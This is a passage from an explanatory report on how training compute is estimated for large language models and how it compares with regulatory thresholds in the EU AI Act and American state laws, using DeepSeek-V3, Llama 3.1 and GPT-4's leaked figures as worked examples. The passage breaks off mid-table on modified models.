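### A larger model below the threshold, a smaller one above it

Parameter count alone does not determine which duties apply to a model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, which was also released in 2024, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B is dense and uses all of them.

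| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | 45 trillion | 4.1 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Llama 3.1 405B passed the threshold about a quarter of the way through pre-training and finished at almost four times that level. The Austrian regulator RTR also puts the Llama model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article in Digital Magazin. Neither model reached 10^26 FLOP.

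The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost the whole gap in compute comes from the active parameters, of which Llama has 11 times as many. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the rule would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly suggest that it was the more heavily regulated of the two.

More recent open models come closer to the threshold. Mistral Large 4, released in 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and would reach 10^25 FLOP at

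10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters, and by the 6ND rule its pre-training on 33 trillion tokens used 3% less compute than the 10^25 threshold. That difference is well within the rule's error, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on what else one counts, such as attention and post-training.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the sizes in the conversion tables refer to active parameters. Pre-training on 36 trillion tokens stays below 10^25 FLOP as long as each token uses fewer than about 46 billion parameters, even if the model has a trillion or more in total.

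### Hardware time and cost

Erben and colleagues count it as an advantage of compute thresholds that compute tracks spending, so the duties fall on the developers with the most resources. How much a developer must spend to reach a threshold follows from the hardware formula. An H100 has a 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP take

10^25 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours.

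| Threshold | H100-hours | On 1,000 chips | On 16,000 chips | On 100,000 chips | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 2.9 days | 4.4 hours | 42 minutes | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.0 million | 293 days | 18 days | 2.9 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 8 years | 183 days | 29 days | $140 million |

A small company or a university department can reach 10^23 FLOP, since a single server with eight H100s would do that much computation in about a year. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a reasonable time takes a cluster of thousands of chips.

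The table's figures can be compared with the actual training of Apertus 70B, which used GH200 chips with the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. At the rate of its first main run, 10^25 FLOP would have taken 8.9 million GPU-hours, a quarter more than in the table. At the 16% utilisation of the later Apertus run, the same compute would have taken nearly 18 million.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed the price of $2 an hour in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) for customers who rent many chips at once. Rental prices change with supply and the length of the contract. Each dollar in the hourly price adds about $7 million to the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million to the cost of one of 10^26, so at $4 an hour the smaller run would cost about $28 million.

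Clark's own figures are lower, at $6.9 million for 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for 10^26, because he assumed training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. He multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $10 million and $104 million. With the same allowance, the 16-bit estimates rise to $21 million and $210 million.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an Epoch AI estimate of "tens of millions of Euros" for a model that meets the 10^25 threshold. The 16-bit estimate falls at the lower end of that range. The 16-bit figure covers only chip rental for the training run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments.

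Clark and the Commission drew different conclusions from these costs. The Commission noted in 2024 that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, though it expected this might change. Clark pointed out that many companies, including European ones, had probably already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more of them than it had planned.

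A start-up with a few hundred million dollars from investors could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations while earning almost nothing. Under California's law, it would be a frontier developer and would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. But it would not have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk until the year after its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passed $500 million.

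## How large was GPT-4, and which thresholds would it cross?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws. OpenAI kept the model's size, data and compute secret, so the figure comes from a leak.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer pre-trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. The report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety.

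OpenAI published some relative figures for GPT-4's training compute. Its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth. But the graphs set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they don't show how many FLOP it took to train any of these models.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) shows how little one can infer from such a graph. The paper estimates GPT-4's size from its loss, assuming that the model followed the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and that loss on program code is comparable to loss on ordinary text. It arrives at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training such a model would take 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 130 times the leaked figure, and would keep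 25,000 A100 chips running at full speed for more than eleven years. One likely reason for the error is that OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which is more predictable than prose, so the model looked larger than it was.

OpenAI does not seem to have released the missing numbers since. Epoch AI's method notes, which include data from May 2025, still give GPT-4 as an example of an estimate based on second-hand reporting.

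### George Hotz's figures

George Hotz, the founder of the autonomous-driving company Comma.ai, gave an early figure for the training run in April 2023. In *A Person of Compute* (2023), he put it at about 100 "person-years". His "person" is a unit of hardware, equal to 64 A100 chips with a combined peak speed of 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this means

100 × 64 × 8,766 ≈ 56 million A100-hours.

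In June he repeated the figure on the podcast Latent Space and described the model as an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters "in each head". He named no source and said he knew less about how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 than about its weights.

The often-quoted total of 1.76 trillion parameters is 8 × 220 billion, and appears in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The article also quotes Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, who wrote that he "might have heard the same". His comment shows that the rumour was circulating among well-connected engineers, but he and Hotz may have had the same source.

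Hotz gave no token count, and it is unclear from his description how many of the eight experts process each token. If GPT-4 was trained on the 13 trillion tokens reported in the later leak, its training compute would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with one expert per token and 3.4 × 10^25 with two. Both totals are above the EU threshold and below the US one.

Hotz's *A Really Big Computer*, published in August 2023 after that leak, gives a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days. This is higher than the leaked total because it implies that the chips ran at 49% of their peak speed, not because Hotz had different information about the hardware.

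### The SemiAnalysis leak

The most detailed account is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a post published on 10 July 2023 in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information from "many sources", but named none of them. In the free part of the post, they state only that GPT-4 is a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters. The detailed figures were for subscribers, but a copy of the full text appeared on GitHub the next day.

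| | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16 of about 111 billion parameters each, of which each token uses two |
| Shared parameters | about 55 billion, for attention |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion |
| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days |
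| Utilisation | 32% to 36% |
| Cost | about $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour |

The figures are mostly consistent with each other. Sixteen experts and the shared part have 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion parameters, and two experts and the shared part have 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward block has twice as many parameters as the attention part, and 111 is about twice 55. With 120 layers, this implies vectors of about 10,700 numbers, a plausible width for such a model.

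The 13 trillion tokens include repeats (two passes over the text and four over the code), so D in the rule is 13 trillion.

The post also misstates the compute for generating one token as 560 TFLOP, or 560 trillion operations. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. Using the published number would raise the training compute to 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP. The cost is also slightly too high, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days use 54 to 60 million chip-hours, not 63 million.

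Patel and Wong also claim that OpenAI would have needed twice as many tokens, 26 trillion instead of 13 trillion, to be compute-optimal. That doesn't follow from the usual 20 tokens per parameter, which would call for 36 trillion tokens counting all parameters, or 5.6 trillion counting only the active ones.

The numbers fit together so well that they are unlikely to have been made up at random. But someone who knew how developers build large transformers could have guessed equally consistent numbers, so consistency alone doesn't show that these came from inside OpenAI.

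Hotz's figures closely match the leak. His April figure of 56 million chip-hours falls within the July post's range of 54 to 60 million. His description of the experts may also be a garbled version of the same design, because sixteen experts used two at a time make eight pairs of 222 billion parameters each. This agreement is strong confirmation only if Hotz had his own source, and he may not have. SemiAnalysis had already written about GPT-4's architecture and training costs in January 2023, three months before his first post, and both may have talked to the same people.

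Many people also cite as confirmation Nvidia's 2024 conference slides, which reportedly used a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and could well know the real size. But the name on the slides does not identify the model as GPT-4, and the figure had been public for months by then, so Nvidia could have taken it from the press. At most, the slides would support the total number of parameters, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens.

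### Two calculations from one leak

With the leaked parameters and tokens, the rule gives

6 × 280 × 10^9 × 13 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method, with the middle of each leaked range (95 days and 34% utilisation), gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 s × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The agreement between the two methods may not confirm the total, because all the inputs come from the same post and some may have been calculated from others. The leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 is almost exactly 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion, so someone probably calculated it with the 6ND rule. Dividing that total by what the chips could have done at full speed gives 35% for 90 days and 32% for 100 days, close to the utilisation in the post. If Patel and Wong or their sources got the utilisation this way, the hardware method just reproduces the total they started from.

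The chip time limits how large the total could have been, even without the leaked utilisation. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could have done 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7 × 10^25 in 100. So if the hardware figures are right, GPT-4's training run could not have reached 10^26 FLOP. At the 20% to 60% utilisation usual for language models, the total would have been between 1.2 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25. To stay below the EU threshold, the chips would have had to run at less than about 16% of their peak. That is low, but utilisation in the later Apertus run was no higher.

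The simple product leaves out the compute for attention. According to the post, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. At that length and the width estimated above, attention would add 4% to 8%. The Decoder also mentions about 2 trillion further tokens for training the model to handle images. If that training adjusted all the active parameters, it took another 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With both additions, the total is at most about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still between the two thresholds.

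### The error of counting all 1.8 trillion parameters

The total number of parameters is the best-known part of the leak, and it is easy to put it into the rule by mistake:

6 × 1.8 × 10^12 × 13 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

This would put GPT-4 above the American threshold, but the result is 6.4 times too high, because only the 280 billion active parameters count.

The leaked hardware figures also rule out a training total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that much computation in 100 days, the 25,000 chips would have had to run at more than twice their peak speed.

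### How wrong could the leak be?

GPT-4's place between the two thresholds survives fairly large errors in the leaked figures. With 13 trillion tokens, training compute falls below 10^25 FLOP only if the model has fewer than

10^25 / (6 × 13 × 10^12) ≈ 128 billion

active parameters, which is less than GPT-3's 175 billion. It exceeds 10^26 only with more than 1.28 trillion. If the 280 billion active parameters are right instead, the limits are 6 trillion and 60 trillion tokens.

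Errors in both figures can add up, however:

| If the true values are | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as leaked | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | above | below |
| half as many parameters | 140 billion | 13 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | just above | below |
| half of both | 140 billion | 6.5 trillion | 5.5 × 10^24 | below | below |
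| double both | 560 billion | 26 trillion | 8.7 × 10^25 | above | just below |

GPT-4 would fall to the EU threshold if both true values were about a third lower than the leaked ones, at 190 billion parameters and 8.8 trillion tokens. Both would have to be more than twice the leaked values for GPT-4 to reach the American threshold.

Epoch AI's commonly quoted estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP also starts from second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, so it isn't an independent check. Epoch AI grades it "Speculative", its lowest confidence level, which means a 90% probability that the true value lies within a factor of 31 either way. That range, from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, includes both thresholds. The grade may overstate the doubt about compute alone, because it is a broad category and reflects whichever of a model's parameters, dataset size and compute is least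 certain. Even the bottom of the range is nearly seven times the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so GPT-4 clearly exceeds that one.

GPT-4's benchmark scores provide evidence that does not depend on the leak. It scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions, while the best earlier language model in OpenAI's comparison, a version of Google's PaLM, scored 70.7%. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 0.78 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The large lead suggests that OpenAI used much more compute than Google did, but better data or methods could explain part of it. The scores are consistent with a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but also with one slightly below 10^25.

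OpenAI's spending provides another rough check on GPT-4's training compute. According to the forum post *Report on Frontier Model Training*, leaks indicate that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. A $63 million run fits easily within that budget. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $290 million. That would have been most of the budget, which also had to cover data and all other computing, so a run that large is unlikely but not impossible.

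GPT-4's training compute was very likely below 10^26 FLOP and likely above 10^25. The claim that it was above 10^25 depends more on the leak, since moderate errors in both leaked figures would overturn it.

### Did lawmakers choose 10^25 because of GPT-4?

The EU settled on its threshold late in the negotiations. A draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in President Biden's executive order of the previous month. Less than two weeks later, negotiators agreed on 10^25. Fortune (2023) reported on 9 December, citing unnamed experts, that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the new threshold.

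If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 was below the threshold in the draft and above the one in the final deal. Negotiators may have lowered the threshold to include GPT-4. They could have known the leaked estimate, which had been public for five months.

The Commission denied this. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, it said at a briefing after the deal that the number was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. After the same briefing, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that it was completely unclear who the stricter rules were for.

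The draft's second test also weakens the theory. Under it, a model would count as having a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. GPT-4 might well have met that test, in which case negotiators did not need a lower compute threshold to bring it under the rules.

Still, the Commission's two statements are hard to separate, because anyone who wanted to capture the frontier models of late 2023 needed some idea of how much compute they had used, and GPT-4 was the obvious example. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* ties the use of training compute to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and the European Commission says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. This evidence suggests that lawmakers aimed at models of GPT-4's class, but it does not show that they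 started from an estimate for GPT-4 and rounded down.

The 10^25 threshold soon seemed to cover more than one model. In March 2024, Clark guessed that Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, had probably passed it too.

### Why 10^26 in the United States?

There is less evidence on the US threshold of 10^26, and most of it dates from after the executive order that introduced it. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) reports that no publicly available model met the threshold at the time, although some companies had probably started to build one that would. People who had worked on the rules called it an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation.

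Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used the same threshold, gave the clearest explanation of its purpose. In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he defended the threshold as a way to exempt models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that the bill would not cover the models already released to the public, which developers had tested for highly hazardous capabilities. To be covered, a model also had to cost at least $100 million to build, which is close to Clark's estimate of $104 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

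The leaked figures for GPT-4 fit this account. They put its training compute at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have needed about 4.6 times as much to cross the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore left GPT-4 out but would cover a successor if compute grew by as large a factor as it had since GPT-3, which was about 70-fold from 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. But Wiener was explaining his own bill, the summer after Biden signed the order, so his letter shows why California's lawmakers kept 10^26 and is only indirect evidence of why the White House had picked it.

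## Which computation counts towards the legal total?

The 6ND estimate for a pre-training run can be far below the legal total, which may also include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens generated by its own 400-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 1.6 × 10^24. If those tokens are only a tenth of what the larger model generated, with the rest discarded, generation takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the smaller model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

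### The wording of the laws

The threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

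The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly.

This broad measure, cumulative training compute, applies to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the annex counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters might be trained on 12 trillion tokens generated by a 100-billion-parameter model. Training takes 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model stays below the lower threshold because generating the text doesn't count towards it, although the cumulative total is about 25 times that threshold.

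California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention most of the other items in the Commission's annex.

| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | counts, though the annex does not name it | counts |
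| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | probably counts | probably counts |
| Private synthetic data | counts, including discarded output | not mentioned |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | need not count | not mentioned |
| Distillation, training the teacher model | need not count | not mentioned |
| Distillation, running the teacher model | probably counts | not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | need not count | unclear |
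| Failed experiments | need not count | not mentioned |
| Merged models | compute behind all the merged weights counts | unclear |
| Recomputation of activations | need not count | not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | need not count | not mentioned |
| Low-precision floating-point operations | count in full | count |
| Integer operations | not mentioned | count |

Neither law counts the computation used to answer users' questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold with President Biden's executive order and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. In the EU, however, this is true only of inference for users, because the forward passes a model runs to generate text that becomes private training data do count towards the total.

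### What generated tokens add

Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training the same model on it once takes another 6N:

generating and training once ≈ 2N + 6N = 8N FLOP per token.

N is again the number of active parameters. A reinforcement-learning stage with 1 trillion such tokens and 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3, takes

8 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 9% of that model's pre-training compute. A quarter of this is generation, which 6ND would miss even if D included the reinforcement-learning tokens. (Full recomputation of activations also raises the coefficient from 6 to 8, but the Commission lets providers leave that out.)

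Developers often generate more text than they use. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. If the provider keeps a fraction f of the generated tokens, the cost per training token is

(2/f + 6) × N,

which is 26N when f is one tenth. If a separate model with M active parameters writes the text, the total for D training tokens is

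C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × M × D / f.

With the 70-billion-parameter student, the 400-billion-parameter teacher and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives:

| Share of generated text kept | Writing the text | Training the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Half | 3.2 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| One tenth | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

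Even if the company keeps all the text the teacher generates, generating it takes nearly twice as much compute as training the student on it. The total passes 10^25 operations once the company keeps less than about 17% of the text.

Read literally, the annex would let the company lower its total back to 8.4 × 10^23 by publishing the text. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt data the provider found on the web, but the exemption applies no matter who generated the data.

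The formulas leave out the computation for attention, which can be substantial when a model writes long chains of reasoning, and for reading the prompts, which takes 2N FLOP per token. They also assume that the model writes each token in a single pass. Erben and colleagues discuss an extreme exception, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and training on the result about 10^11, so counting only the training passes would have captured 0.2% of the total.

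### Distilled and merged models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not require providers to count the compute used to train the teacher. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher had learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. None of that would count towards the student's total, which would stay at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the company used all the text.

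A teacher can also supply its next-token probabilities for an existing text instead of writing new text. This again takes one forward pass per token. The annex doesn't mention this case, but under the general rule the provider should probably count the compute.

In another passage of the guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does with a model after the large pre-training run as further development of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. On that reading, a company's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model would remain part of that model and carry the same duties, however little compute the distillation took. Yet the annex excludes the teacher's training compute from the total even where teacher and student count as the same model. It is unclear how to reconcile the two passages.

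Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and the provider has to count the compute behind all the weights it combines. Erben and colleagues add that a shared starting point should count only once. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and merges them:

6 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

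Adding up the totals of the three finished models instead would count the base model three times and give 2.1 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. The Commission doesn't address this point, but counting the base model once seems the natural reading, since the company trained it only once.

Averaging several saved versions from a single run adds almost nothing to the total. Erben and colleagues would also not add up the compute of models that stay separate and only share the work of answering questions.

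### Failed runs and number formats

The Commission lets providers leave out compute that improved the model only through what people learnt from it, including exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would likewise ignore discarded branches of development and count only the final training run. They compare such experiments to earlier research, which also helps a new model without being part of its training.

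When a run goes wrong and resumes from an earlier saved version, the discarded steps are harder to classify. They do not contribute to the final weights, so by the same logic they need not count, but the annex does not mention this case. The classification matters most when compute is estimated from chip time. If failed runs take up half as many chip-hours as the successful one, a provider that enters all its chip-hours in the hardware formula will report a total 50% too high. To avoid a similar overcount, the formula needs the model utilisation, which leaves out recomputation.

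All floating-point operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their precision. This makes sense if compute is meant to indicate capability, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, according to Erben and colleagues.

Integer arithmetic is a gap in the EU's wording, since the threshold, unlike California's, refers only to floating-point operations.

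Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for large BitNet models, which replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. But they get this number by dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic consume, and an addition that uses less energy is still one operation. Counting the operations that the chips actually perform, as Erben and colleagues themselves advise, would give a much higher coefficient.

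### How much compute goes into post-training?

Few developers publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study in 2025, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information.

For Llama 3.1 405B they estimate about 1%. They assume 9,000 steps of fine-tuning with 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example:

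6 × 405 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 16,000 × 9,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The number of examples per step is a guess based on the pre-training batch size, and the estimate covers only the training itself. If the same model had generated ten candidate answers for each one Meta used, the coefficient would rise from 6 to 26 and the share to about 4%.

Some techniques take far less compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model partly with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This stage used about 150 million tokens. Each token took 6N FLOP for training and 2N for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, so the stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total. It raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2 with roughly 0.001% of the compute used in the original pre-training.

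DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the early case of a much larger share. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that post-training took about 20% of its compute. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so

total = 3.3 × 10^24 / 0.8 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

of which about 8 × 10^23 went into post-training. At 8N per token, this would have paid for 2.8 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, more text than Llama 2 70B saw in its entire pre-training. That seems a lot for an early reasoning model, so the 20% may be too high.

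R1 was well below 10^25 FLOP on either count, but the same share could take other models over the threshold. If post-training makes up a share s of the total, a model reaches 10^25 once its pre-training exceeds

10^25 × (1 − s).

If computation other than pre-training makes up 1% of the legal total, pre-training can use up to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP before the total reaches the threshold of 10^25. This limit falls to 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the share is 20%, and to 5 × 10^24 if it is 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Ignoring the compute used by attention, about 0.76 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would bring its total to the threshold.

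The 1% for Llama and the 20% for R1 are both outside estimates for older models, so neither is a safe assumption for a model from 2026.

### A proposal for standard accounting

According to Erben and colleagues, no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different model designs and ways of training. They propose counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases, computation would count if it either updates the parameters itself or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

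Under this test, the computation for self-play counts, as does running a teacher that supplies probabilities to a student, but generating text that other developers could also use for training does not. Excluding that text is the proposal's largest difference from the Commission's guidelines. For the 70-billion-parameter student, the total is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP under the proposal if the text is reusable, and 2.4 × 10^24 under the guidelines even if the company discarded none of the text.

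The test is hard to apply consistently. In their analysis of Tülu, Erben and colleagues exclude the computation used to generate the model's own answers, because others could reuse those answers. But the answers depended on the state of the model that wrote them, so under the test's second question, that computation should arguably count.

They also want providers to estimate compute by both the hardware method and the parameter method, and to use the geometric mean of the two results. In 23 cases that they examined, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the parameter method gives 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method 1.4 times as much, the mean is

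√(8.0 × 10^24 × 1.12 × 10^25) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The provider would be below the threshold, although one of its two estimates is above it. Reporting both helps mainly because a large gap between them can alert the regulator to an omission or a mistake.

Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. For the 2-trillion-token run of Apertus 1.5, the parameter method gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while the chip-time method, assuming 30% utilisation, gives 1.6 × 10^24. Their geometric mean is 1.2 × 10^24, but the total calculated from the developers' logs is about 9.2 × 10^23, which is closer to the parameter estimate.

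To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. They argue that this is within the error of the estimates. Near a threshold, though, the untracked compute can determine whether the total exceeds it. For example, a provider with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of tracked compute and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of untracked compute has a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above a threshold of 10^25, even though the untracked part is only 18% of the total.

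A small share of compute can also have a large effect. The study cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training compute. So regulators could still ask for details of a technique that falls below the 20% limit.

Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not state the Commission's position. The Commission drew on advice from the same pool of experts for its guidelines, but the guidelines let a provider choose either estimation method and contain no 20% exemption.

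### Permitted error and notification

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. With a 30% error, a model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have just reached the threshold of 10^25, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could be just below it.

An assumed utilisation can be wrong by more than that. In the Apertus example, the figure from the logs is over 40% lower than the estimate from chip time.

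A provider that estimates its compute before the large pre-training run must include the later stages. If it plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total exceeds the threshold, although pre-training alone does not. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and the notification must include both the estimate and the method behind it.

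If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute for as long as it develops or offers the model. Updates after release can add to the total, because the Commission treats them as further development of the same model. Recital 111 refers only to methods used before deployment, but one can regard each update as a new deployment. The two rounds of pre-training for Apertus 70B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Two more rounds like the latest one, at 1.1 × 10^24 each, would bring the model to the threshold, although no single run would come close to it.

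If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative, and the extra duties then apply. It can also fine the provider.

Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify the regulator in three stages: when they have committed the chips, after training, and once the model is final. Their timing for the first stage is not quite consistent. In one place they estimate that a company knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross the threshold, and in another that it decides on chips three to four weeks before training. An early notice gives the regulator time to prepare, but it contains little information about risk because nobody can test the model yet.

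### When another company modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's General FAQ presents this fraction as a firm rule.

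If the modifier trains all the parameters of the original model, N cancels out and the criterion becomes a third of the original tokens. For Llama 2 70B, that is about 670 billion tokens. Many modifiers save compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of new ones. They then skip the gradients for the frozen weights, and the cost falls from 6N to about 4N per token. In that case, the modifier needs half the original tokens to reach the limit:

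4 × N × (D/2) = 2 × N × D = (6 × N × D)/3.

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original took. The Commission then replaces the original model's compute with the relevant legal threshold. The limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. This can make the limit much lower:

| Original model | Training compute | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if it does not |
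|---|---|---|---|
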